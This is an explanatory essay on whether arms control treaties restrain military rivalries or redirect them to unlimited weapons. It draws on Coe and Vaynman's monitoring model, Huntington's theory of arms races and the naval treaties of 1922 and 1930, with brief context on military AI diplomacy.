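# Whether arms control treaties constrain military AI competition or channel it elsewhere

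## What do arms control treaties do, and how could we tell whether they constrain or channel?

In arms control, rivals agree to limit the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Most scholars start from the 1961 definition by the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin: military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it breaks out, and to lower the political and economic costs of being ready for it. The practice is old but uncommon. The political scientist Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

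That definition doesn't require fewer weapons. In *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), Schelling argued that even enemies can both gain from an accommodation, but that the level of armament would not necessarily fall. Most treaties also cover only some weapons. A navy barred from building battleships can build cruisers, and a government that saves money on missiles can spend it on aircraft. A treaty constrains a rivalry if total military effort, or the danger that effort creates, ends up lower than it would have been without the treaty. It channels the rivalry if effort moves from weapons the treaty limits to weapons it doesn't, whether or not the total falls, so one treaty can do some of both.

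New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and no treaty replaced it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses that expiry alongside the adoption of AI by the militaries of nuclear-armed states. Knowing whether past treaties restrained competition or moved it elsewhere would help us judge what to expect now that New START has expired, and what a future treaty on AI could achieve.

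### Limits, verification and transparency

A limit is the cap or ban itself. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that the ban was narrow because it covered only missiles on land and only two countries. Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft stayed legal.

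Verification is how one party to a treaty checks that another is complying. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed and which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a radiation detector that told the two apart by their neutron signatures. Other treaties require much less, sometimes only that each state report on itself. Vaynman describes the trade-off behind this variety. Closer checks catch violations sooner and more reliably, but they require money and equipment and may reveal the inspected side's vulnerabilities to a rival.

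A transparency measure obliges a state to reveal information, for example through data exchanges, notifications or overflights, whether or not it also caps anything. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to something looser, which was to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls this a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it restrains nothing and has no enforcement or verification. Schelling and Halperin's wider definition of arms control would probably include it.

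Information can affect how much states build. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) describes how the British government authorised four extra battleships in 1909 because it wrongly suspected Germany of secretly exceeding its announced programme. Britain might not have built them if the two countries had had a trusted exchange of data, even without a cap on either navy.

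### What counts as military AI

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, from intelligence analysis and decision support to autonomous weapons and cyber operations. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons attract most of the diplomatic attention, but they are a small part of military AI. In replies that the UN Secretary-General summarised in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), governments also listed analysis of surveillance data, support for commanders' decisions, detection of cyber intrusions, logistics, maintenance and training. The term AI is also loosely defined. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses it as a catch-all for computing techniques that solve problems that once required human thought. A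 program that sorts satellite images or schedules repairs has no obvious equivalent to a battleship's tonnage, which a treaty can cap.

No treaty between major powers caps military AI. The longest-running talks, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deal only with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 the convention's review conference failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the move, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text whose legal form is undecided.

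The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if both keep to it, the understanding covers who decides to launch such strikes and does not limit what either side may build.

### Four possible results

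When two rivals limit one kind of weapon, the competition between them may shrink. Argentina and Chile ended a twelve-year naval race in 1902 with a pact that limited their fleets and sent their remaining boundary disputes to arbitration.

The competition may also move to areas the treaty does not limit, which Huntington thought was the normal outcome. He wrote that agreements seldom disarm anyone, but remove certain areas from the competition and "direct that competition into other channels". The best-known case is the naval treaty of 1922, which capped battleships but not most smaller ships.

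A treaty may even make a rivalry worse. Huntington gave the hypothetical example of a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles, which might be disastrous if it set off a race in the number of aircraft and bases.

A treaty may also change nothing. In 1936 the United States accepted a six-year pause in building 10,000-ton cruisers, but it gave up nothing by doing so because it had already started every such cruiser that the 1930 London naval treaty allowed it. Some international relations theorists regard this as typical. Vaynman, who does not take a side, summarises their view as being that arms control either reflects what powerful states already want to do or serves secondary diplomatic goals.

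These outcomes are hard to tell apart because each is a comparison with what the rivals would have built without the treaty (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. Comparing the years before and after a treaty does not solve the problem, since arms spending rises and falls for many reasons. British naval spending, for example, fell from about £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, in the middle of the race with Germany and with no treaty between them. If the two governments had signed one in 1904, observers might well have credited it with the drop.

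The Argentine–Chilean pact raises the same doubt, because exhaustion might have ended the race without it. In August 1901 Chile's president told the American minister that his country could not afford the burden of armaments, and Argentina was also under severe strain. But the two presidents had already agreed to restrain spending in 1899, also for lack of money, and that agreement broke down two years later when the boundary dispute flared up again. This suggests that poverty alone was not enough to end the race, and that settling the boundary did at least as much as the naval limits.

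To estimate what would have happened without a treaty, we can look at building programmes that a government approved before it signed, at weapons or countries outside the treaty, or at what happens once the treaty ends. All of this evidence needs careful interpretation. For example, a government about to negotiate has a motive to announce ships it does not mean to build, and Huntington regarded most disarmament proposals as manoeuvres in the arms race.

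### A worked example

Invented numbers make the comparison concrete. Suppose that without a treaty a state would spend 60 on battleships and 40 on other arms, or 100 in total. A treaty caps battleship spending at 20, which removes 40. The displacement share is the part of this 40 that reappears in unlimited weapons:

displacement share = rise in spending on unlimited weapons ÷ fall in spending on limited weapons

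Both changes are differences from the no-treaty estimate, not from the previous year's budget.

| Battleships | Other arms | Displacement share | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0% | 60 | Pure constraint |
| 20 | 50 | 25% | 70 | Mostly constraint, some channelling |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 100 | Pure channelling |
| 20 | 90 | 125% | 110 | The treaty has increased the total |

The displacement share was devised for this reference and is not an established measure. Its main use is to show how much depends on the counterfactual. In the second row, an observer sees 20 spent on battleships and 50 on other arms, and the share is 25%. The same published budgets would give a share of 0% if spending on other arms would have reached 50 without the treaty, because no spending moved. They would give a share of 100% if the admirals had already lost faith in battleships and would have spent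 only 30 on them, because the treaty then removed just 10 and all 10 went to other arms.

### Why spending is not enough

Even a perfect spending estimate would not show whether the redirected effort was safer or more dangerous than what it replaced. *The Purposes of Arms Control* sets out the reasoning of those who judge treaties by their effect on stability. On this view, large land-based missiles are destabilising because an enemy's missiles can destroy them, while missile submarines are much harder to attack. If a treaty moved all the money from land-based missiles to submarines, the displacement share would be 100% and total spending would be unchanged, yet each side would have less to gain from striking first. A campaigner for disarmament, who wants smaller arsenals and a weaker arms industry, could reasonably call the same treaty a failure. Schelling favoured the stability view. In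 his 1960 essay, reprinted as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), he argues that cooperation with an enemy can improve a country's military posture and need not mean renouncing it.

Huntington also argued that channelling could reduce the risk of war. He distinguished races in quantity, in which states accumulate more of the weapons they already have, from races in quality, in which they replace those weapons with better ones. In a race in quantity, the state with more resources and determination tends to gain a permanent lead, and its rival may prefer to fight before that happens. A new type of weapon largely cancels any existing lead, and both sides tend to develop it at about the same time. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and exploded a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the American one. Races in quality therefore tend towards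 equality, which Huntington thought made war less likely.

He also argued that growing forces take more and more money and people out of civilian life, and that governments stir up hostility towards the rival to justify the sacrifice. New weapons, by contrast, mostly replace old ones. While ironclads were replacing wooden warships, British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867.

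Huntington concluded that treaties limiting numbers push rivals towards innovation and so make war less likely, while treaties limiting innovation push them back towards numbers and make it more likely. By this reasoning, a treaty with a displacement share of 100% could be a success.

The historical record supports this only weakly. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors added a table classifying the thirteen arms races Huntington studied. Of the five that ended in war, four were races in numbers and the fifth was mixed. But two other races in numbers lasted twenty years each and then petered out. The table also lists the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out in 1912, two years before Britain and Germany went to war. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two would change the pattern.

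A more serious objection concerns nuclear weapons in particular. Huntington thought equality between rivals made them safer, but two equal arsenals can still be very dangerous if each can destroy the other on the ground. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Fast, accurate missiles threaten the forces that would retaliate, and effective missile defences could weaken any retaliation by those that survive. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a strong reason to use them early in a crisis.

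The 1987 editors had related worries, above all that very short warning times could produce a war nobody wanted. They also pointed to the MIRV, a missile carrying several warheads, each with its own target. The United States introduced it in 1970 and the Soviet Union matched it, which undermined America's own land-based missiles. This race in quality tended towards parity, much as Huntington had predicted. Because one MIRV could threaten several enemy missiles, a treaty that capped the number of missiles and so pushed effort into multiple warheads could lower spending while raising the danger.

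## Why do rivals limit some weapons and leave others free?

When a treaty limits one weapon, effort can move only to weapons the treaty leaves out, so the choice of what to limit shapes later competition. Some weapons remain unrestricted because rivals cannot verify limits on them without revealing too much. Governments also deliberately leave out weapons where they expect to win an unrestricted competition, and they sometimes limit only weapons they had little interest in building.

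### A model of arming and monitoring

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. Two rivals that would be equally matched after an arms race could in principle agree to stay equally matched without one and save the money. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove it is complying by letting its rival's inspectors in, and they ask why states so often refuse to do so.

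Their model has two states that divide some disputed matter, such as territory or influence, over many periods. One of them, the arming state, can build a new weapon. The other, the monitoring state, watches for this and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. The model treats all these responses as one costly conflict. Each period runs as follows:

1. The monitoring state either starts a conflict or offers a division of the disputed matter.
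2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. The investment has a modest chance of succeeding in any one period.
4. If the investment succeeds, both states know at once. If it fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if the arming state has opened itself to monitoring.

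Without a deal, the arming state invests in arming because a newly armed state can demand better terms. The monitoring state then has to tolerate this or start a conflict, and either way both states waste resources. The arming state also stays closed to monitoring because access would help its rival in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the programme, since both sides know it will arm.

In a deal, the arming state promises not to arm and the monitoring state offers it better terms in return. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, the better terms end. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both states can arm and monitor each other.

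### When a state's own intelligence is enough

In a closed deal, the monitoring state relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Such a deal is possible only if the arming state would lose at least as much from cheating as it could hope to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W−V]

- δ is the weight the states give to the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1.
- λ is the chance that arming succeeds in one period.
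- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning the value the two states save by avoiding arms spending and conflict. It is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance.
- k is the cost of trying to arm for one period.
- W is what the arming state can expect in future once it has the weapon.
- V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.

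The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from having the weapon (W−V) times the chance of getting it, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment. The arming state loses its reward if its cheating comes to light, either because the attempt succeeds, with probability λ, or because it fails and the monitoring state notices, with probability τ(1−λ).

Suppose that δ = 0.95, k = 0.2, S = 2 and W−V = 8, which are invented numbers. Everything in dispute is then worth 1/(1−0.95) = 20 over all periods, and the deal saves a tenth of that. If λ is 0.1, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.56. The expected punishment is 0.95 × 2 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal holds only if the punishment is at least as large as the temptation, so τ must be at least (0.56 − 0.19) ÷ 1.71, or about 22%.

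If a state can build the weapon twice as fast, λ doubles to 0.2, the temptation rises to 1.32, and the expected punishment becomes 0.38 + 1.52τ. The chance of detection, τ, must then be at least 62% for the expected punishment to match the temptation, which is almost three times the chance needed before.

| Case | λ | S | W−V | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow weapon | 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 22% |
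| Faster weapon | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 62% |
| Faster weapon, smaller gain from cheating | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 37% |
| Slow weapon, deal saves half as much | 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 54% |

The percentages illustrate the direction of each effect, not its real size. V and S stay fixed here, but in the full model they can change with λ.

The third row shows why a partial limit can be easier to agree on than a ban. If a state skilled in nuclear technology may keep a hundred warheads, a few more hidden ones add little to its power. Under a ban, the first few would add a great deal, so its rival would need to watch it more closely.

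The fourth row extends the model beyond the paper to cover channelling. Coe and Vaynman include only one kind of weapon, so states cannot shift their effort to another. If half of what a deal saves goes into other arms (a displacement share of 50%), the surplus falls from 2 to 1, the arming state has less to lose if the deal collapses, and the detection needed rises from 22% to 54%. Easy substitutes might therefore make a treaty more fragile. But they might also reduce the temptation to cheat, since a state that can increase its power legally has less need of the banned weapon. We cannot determine from the model which effect would be larger.

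The condition favours limits on weapons that are slow to build, easy to see and unlike anything civilians use. Coe and Vaynman expect a closed deal on warships to be easier than one on cyber weapons with a similar military effect. If they are right, the weapons that treaties leave free will tend to be small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian goods. Any effort a treaty displaces would then move towards weapons that are harder for rivals to monitor.

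### When inspectors have to come in

If a state's own intelligence falls short, the two sides can try an open deal, in which the arming state also admits inspectors, permits overflights or hands over data. This access raises τ. If it revealed only whether the state was complying, some open deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The monitoring state would lose nothing by trying, because it would see any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal.

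Real inspections also expose vulnerabilities, such as a base's layout and what else it holds, which would help the monitoring state to attack it. This transparency–security trade-off puts an upper bound on how much access the arming state can safely give:

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

Wₒ is what the monitoring state would get from a conflict begun while the arming state is still open to inspection. The right side is the total the two states can divide. The left side adds up what each could get by openly breaking the deal. The monitoring state could attack or build up its forces using what it had learned, and the arming state could expel the inspectors and then arm. The 1 is the value of the current period, in which the arming state has already accepted an offer. If the left side is larger, no division can satisfy both states. More access raises Wₒ, so at some level of access the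 deal stops being safe.

An open deal therefore needs enough access to deter cheating but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit it. Suppose the most access the arming state can safely give yields a 50% chance of detection, and the detection requirements in the table still apply. The two states could then limit the slow weapon, which needs a 22% chance, but not the faster one, which needs 62%, even though both states would gain from limiting it.

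The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Plants that produce the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few and slow, so inspectors need to visit only a few places. But a state could quickly turn that material into a warhead at any of many military bases and pass off the work as ordinary explosives testing. Verifying a ban on this step would require access to far more secrets. The trade-off also depends on the state. A country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant factories, has less to lose from inspections than one where the army owns the factories and the government conceals its weaknesses.

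The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that access to those bases could have given the United States a list of targets, and Iran might have refused any deal that included it.

### Evidence from Iraq and the great powers

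Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their example of a deal that failed because inspections were too dangerous for the inspected country. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm this on its own. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, and most of the biological programme stayed hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

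To be convincing, inspections had to cover Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the office also protected him, while the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed inspectors almost entirely at sites like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

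Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence can support, because it holds only if Washington would have left Saddam in power once it had proof that he had disarmed.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship's construction over several years. They discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Countries with conscription could expand an army quickly, and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors could have policed such limits, because the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919 and even French officials admitted that the supervision worked.

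Britain would not accept inspection of its own arms. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low some stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise, made in the Locarno treaty of 1925, to defend it against a German attack. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The powers therefore did not limit soldiers or aircraft, and competition in them continued. This is consistent with treaties channelling competition into unrestricted weapons, but it does not show that money saved on battleships paid for bombers.

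A 1951 CIA report described the same dilemma. More thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would be more likely to expose American secrets. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but adopted a similar idea in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had by then improved each side's national technical means (remote sensors for monitoring a rival without its help). The INF Treaty needed inspectors because satellites could lose track of mobile missiles, and the two sides agreed to it only after narrowing the inspectors' access.

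These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. That figure measures the size of the rivalries, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman infer more loosely that the trade-off probably explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms, since a severe one arose at some point in each setting.

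The cases were chosen for their variety, so they show that the trade-off can operate in very different conditions but not how often it does. They leave out rivals that never considered a treaty. Officials may also exaggerate the danger of inspections. By the mid-1980s, Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals resisted inspectors largely to hide waste and incompetence. If the generals' objections were partly an excuse, similar objections in other archives may be too.

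Another possible explanation of the interwar pattern is that governments tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones free. *The Purposes of Arms Control* gives this some support, since the League of Nations' disarmament conference placed a high priority on offensive arms. But Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the British and American records they consulted that the distinction decided which arms the powers limited. Each government described the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

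### Why agreements come when they do

Weapons and satellites change slowly, while agreements often follow years of deadlock. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) connects the timing of agreements to political volatility, meaning changes inside a country that might alter its foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest. Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival, which international relations scholars usually treat as a cause of conflict, can also make agreement possible.

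A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat will not sign an agreement. If a new leader takes power in the rival state and the estimate falls towards 50%, a deal becomes worth the risk, provided that it includes strict monitoring. Vaynman calls this risking. A government that is 90% sure of its rival's restraint may be content with an informal understanding. If upheaval makes it less sure, it has a reason to hedge by asking for a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of data. On this account, a government can have reason to seek an agreement because new leaders might be different, even if it does not know that they are more peaceful.

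The book combines a statistical analysis of arms control agreements with case studies, the longest of which covers the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new leaders in Moscow really meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out how Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal would affect American policy. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped produce the treaty.

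The same case also supports the earlier model, in which the two sides agreed because they came to see inspections as less dangerous. Both explanations could be true, since a new leadership can also reconsider what it needs to keep secret, but one treaty is not enough to tell which mattered more. If Vaynman is right, upheaval can lead rivals to limit weapons they had left free because satellites alone could not monitor them.

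### Limiting what the rival does well

Which weapons states limit depends partly on what they can check, but also on what they want from arms control. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer traces these aims to different beliefs about what causes war. Campaigners for disarmament blame arms industries and military lobbies, and often accept a narrow treaty as a first step towards breaking those groups' influence. Supporters of stability blame weapons that reward striking first, and prefer permanent limits on them. Others blame aggressive states. They want arms control to give an advantage to countries that defend the existing order, and they see a treaty as a temporary tool that those countries can drop when circumstances change.

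Some supporters of arms control treaties want them to channel competition into areas that favour their own side. A government with this aim limits the weapons in which its rival is strong and leaves free those in which it expects to win. It can also use a treaty to delay competition until its technology or domestic politics has caught up, as some American officials hoped to do with the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

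The INF Treaty is the clearest example in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018). It removed the Soviet missiles that threatened America's European allies. Both countries could still build missiles launched from ships and aircraft, but the United States had advantages in geography, organisation and allies, and made rapid progress with these missiles. Maurer sees a similar imbalance in the 1991 START I treaty, which required the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its heavy intercontinental missiles, a type the United States did not have.

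A rule with the same terms for both sides can therefore produce different displacement shares. The United States had good substitutes for the missiles it gave up, better than the Soviet Union's. But Maurer relies mainly on what American officials wrote in private or told Congress, which is better evidence of what they hoped for than of what happened. Officials who need sceptical senators' votes also have a reason to present a compromise as an advantage.

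Some American critics think treaties usually favor the other side. The foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a monograph from the hawkish American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, describes a century in which the United States expected its partners to keep agreements faithfully and ended up worse off. This is hard to reconcile with Maurer's account of American negotiators, but in both accounts the parties keep competing under a treaty.

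Maurer lists several possible reasons a government would accept a treaty designed to weaken it. A rival may deceive it, or a leader in political trouble may want the prestige of an agreement, as some observers believe Gorbachev did. The two sides may make different forecasts. Each may also gain something different. In 1922, Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States, which agreed in return not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific.

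Critics reply that a treaty one party sees as unfair will not last, if that party signs it at all. Egel and Vaynman write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that there is little basis for negotiation unless all parties see benefits. Maurer's own history supports them. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have let the United States keep its nuclear weapons for the time being while banning everyone else's. Moscow accepted a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 only after it had caught up in atmospheric testing. When the Pentagon wanted more missile defence sites than the Soviet Union would be allowed, Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that Moscow would agree only to equal numbers.

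An unequal treaty can still be stable. Coe and Vaynman's results depend on whether a deal creates a surplus, not on how the two sides divide it. A state may keep to a treaty that gives it only a small part of the benefit, as long as it would do worse without one. Egel and Vaynman recommend exploring treaties with asymmetric terms, in which each side gives up something different. A treaty is at greater risk when one side's advantage grows after signing, which may happen if the treaty caps the other side's best weapons and technology in the uncapped field improves quickly. The disadvantaged state may then decide that it would be better off leaving.

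### Did states promise only what was easy?

A government can also keep its plans almost unchanged by agreeing to limit only weapons it did not intend to build. In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law observed that states generally keep their treaties even without the threat of punishment, and concluded that punishment matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states generally comply but rejected that conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign and may choose ones that are easy to keep.

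They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears about the same number of wrong notes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier music, so her count means little unless she also considers how difficult the pieces were.

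Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the displacement calculation, depth corresponds to the fall in spending on limited weapons that the treaty requires. A treaty with no depth requires no such fall, so it frees no spending to move to other weapons. Its signatories can comply perfectly while competing as before.

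Downs and colleagues use a model of a trade agreement to show why deep treaties might be rare. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and either can punish cheating by suspending the agreement for a time. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A cut of 5% holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but even the threat of ending cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37%. Governments that cannot or will not punish each other will therefore tend to sign shallow treaties and comply with them.

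According to one study of American arms agreements since 1945, the two SALT agreements on long-range missiles required little of either side. The INF Treaty, START I and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe required much larger cuts. But it is uncertain how much these later treaties restrained the Soviet Union, because that depends on what it would have built without them, and the Soviet political system no longer exists.

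Coe and Vaynman set this problem aside by assuming in their model that the arming state would arm without a deal, since otherwise the two states would not need one. Downs and colleagues suspect that many real treaties resemble the excluded case, in which the state would not have armed anyway. The two papers also describe different kinds of selection. States may choose limits that are easy to check or limits that require them to give up little, and a limit can have one property without the other. For example, satellites can count missile silos just as easily whether or not a government wanted to dig more.

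A later dispute about an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions shows the limits of the selection argument. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether countries complied because of their legal commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to make it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to comply and still change what they do. Evidence of selection is therefore a reason to lower an estimate of a treaty's effect, but not necessarily to zero. The dispute doesn't show how strong either effect is in arms control, because countries do not usually fear a surprise attack from their monetary partners.

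Cheating provides some evidence of a treaty's depth, because a state has no reason to break a limit that doesn't restrict anything it wants to do. The Soviet Union violated SALT II by developing the SS-25 missile, as Egel and Vaynman point out, so even a treaty that Downs and colleagues considered shallow prohibited something Moscow wanted. They describe the 1922 naval treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever written and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan broke its rules systematically and often in secret, and American and Italian ships were larger than permitted or declared. These violations weakened the treaty, but they also suggest that it prohibited ships that navies wanted to build.

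## Did the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 stop a race or move it to other ships?

In 1916 the United States began a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which were as large as battleships but faster and less heavily armoured. Navies called both types capital ships. Congress wanted the whole programme under construction by July 1919, but wartime work on other vessels delayed it and Congress removed the deadline (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938). By November 1921 the country had finished one of the sixteen ships and spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen.

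Japan was pursuing a plan for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) dates the plan to before the First World War. Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921 (Fanning, 1994, *Peace and Disarmament*). The navy soon took 32% of the national budget, compared with 12% in the United States and 9% in Britain. American planners worried about the new Japanese ships but seem never to have considered that Japan might be reacting to America's 1916 naval programme. Britain, which still had the largest fleet, planned four more battlecruisers of about 43,000 tons each.

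### What the 1922 treaty limited

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap all fifteen unfinished ships if Britain and Japan made similar sacrifices. His plan, in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), also called for a pause of at least ten years in building capital ships. Five countries signed a treaty the following February. The text in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922) gives these limits on each navy's total tonnage:

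| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The ten-year pause had exceptions, one of which let Britain build two new battleships. In his history *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, Walsh (1944), chairman of the US Senate's naval committee, counts thirty American ships scrapped, eleven of them new and unfinished. The United States completed two of the other four unfinished ships as battleships and converted two into aircraft carriers.

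Cruisers were smaller and faster than battleships, and they scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked trade. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked. Hughes had also wanted to cap total tonnage. He proposed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers for the United States, the same for Britain, and 270,000 for Japan, with separate totals for submarines. But France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it needed to fight them, so Hughes settled for limiting the size of each ship. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, traces the 10,000-ton and 8-inch limits to the British Hawkins class, which displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns.

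The number of cruisers remained unlimited in 1922 because France and Britain could not agree about submarines. Coe and Vaynman's argument that the powers limited what they could watch explains this gap poorly, because a large cruiser took years to build and was hard to hide, and in 1930 three of the same powers capped cruisers without any inspections.

### Cruisers and submarines after 1922

The international relations scholar Hedley Bull judged in 1971 that the treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines". Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, quotes this passage, in which Bull adds that within two years all the signatories were laying down cruisers of the maximum permitted size. Figures that the Admiralty gave Parliament, printed in Hansard (1931), show how many cruisers each navy completed:

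| Year | Britain | United States | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1922 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1923 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1924 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1925 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1926 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1927 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1928 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1929 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1930 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ships begun after the treaty appear only in the later rows. For example, the five Kent-type cruisers that Britain was building in early 1925 were not finished until 1928. The five navies' completions rose slightly, from 31 cruisers in the first half of the decade to 36 in the second. Britain's total doubled from 7 to 14, and France and Italy's combined total rose from 0 to 9, but Japan's fell from 14 to 8 and America's from 10 to 5.

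Cruisers changed more in size than in number. According to Hansard (1930), Britain laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less between 1918 and July 1930. The 1922 treaty's upper limit had become the normal size, and in 1927 Time magazine blamed it for a new type of "super-cruiser". Designers struggled to fit 8-inch guns, high speed and adequate armour into 10,000 tons, and in 1926 the Admiralty's controller thought that Britain's latest cruisers had too much gun and too little protection.

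Some of this building would have happened without the treaty. Japan's 1920 programme already included twelve cruisers, thirty-two destroyers and twenty-eight submarines. In the same year an American admiral presented a plan for ten cruisers of 10,000 tons, the size that the treaty later made the maximum. The navy needed ships with enough fuel to cross the Pacific.

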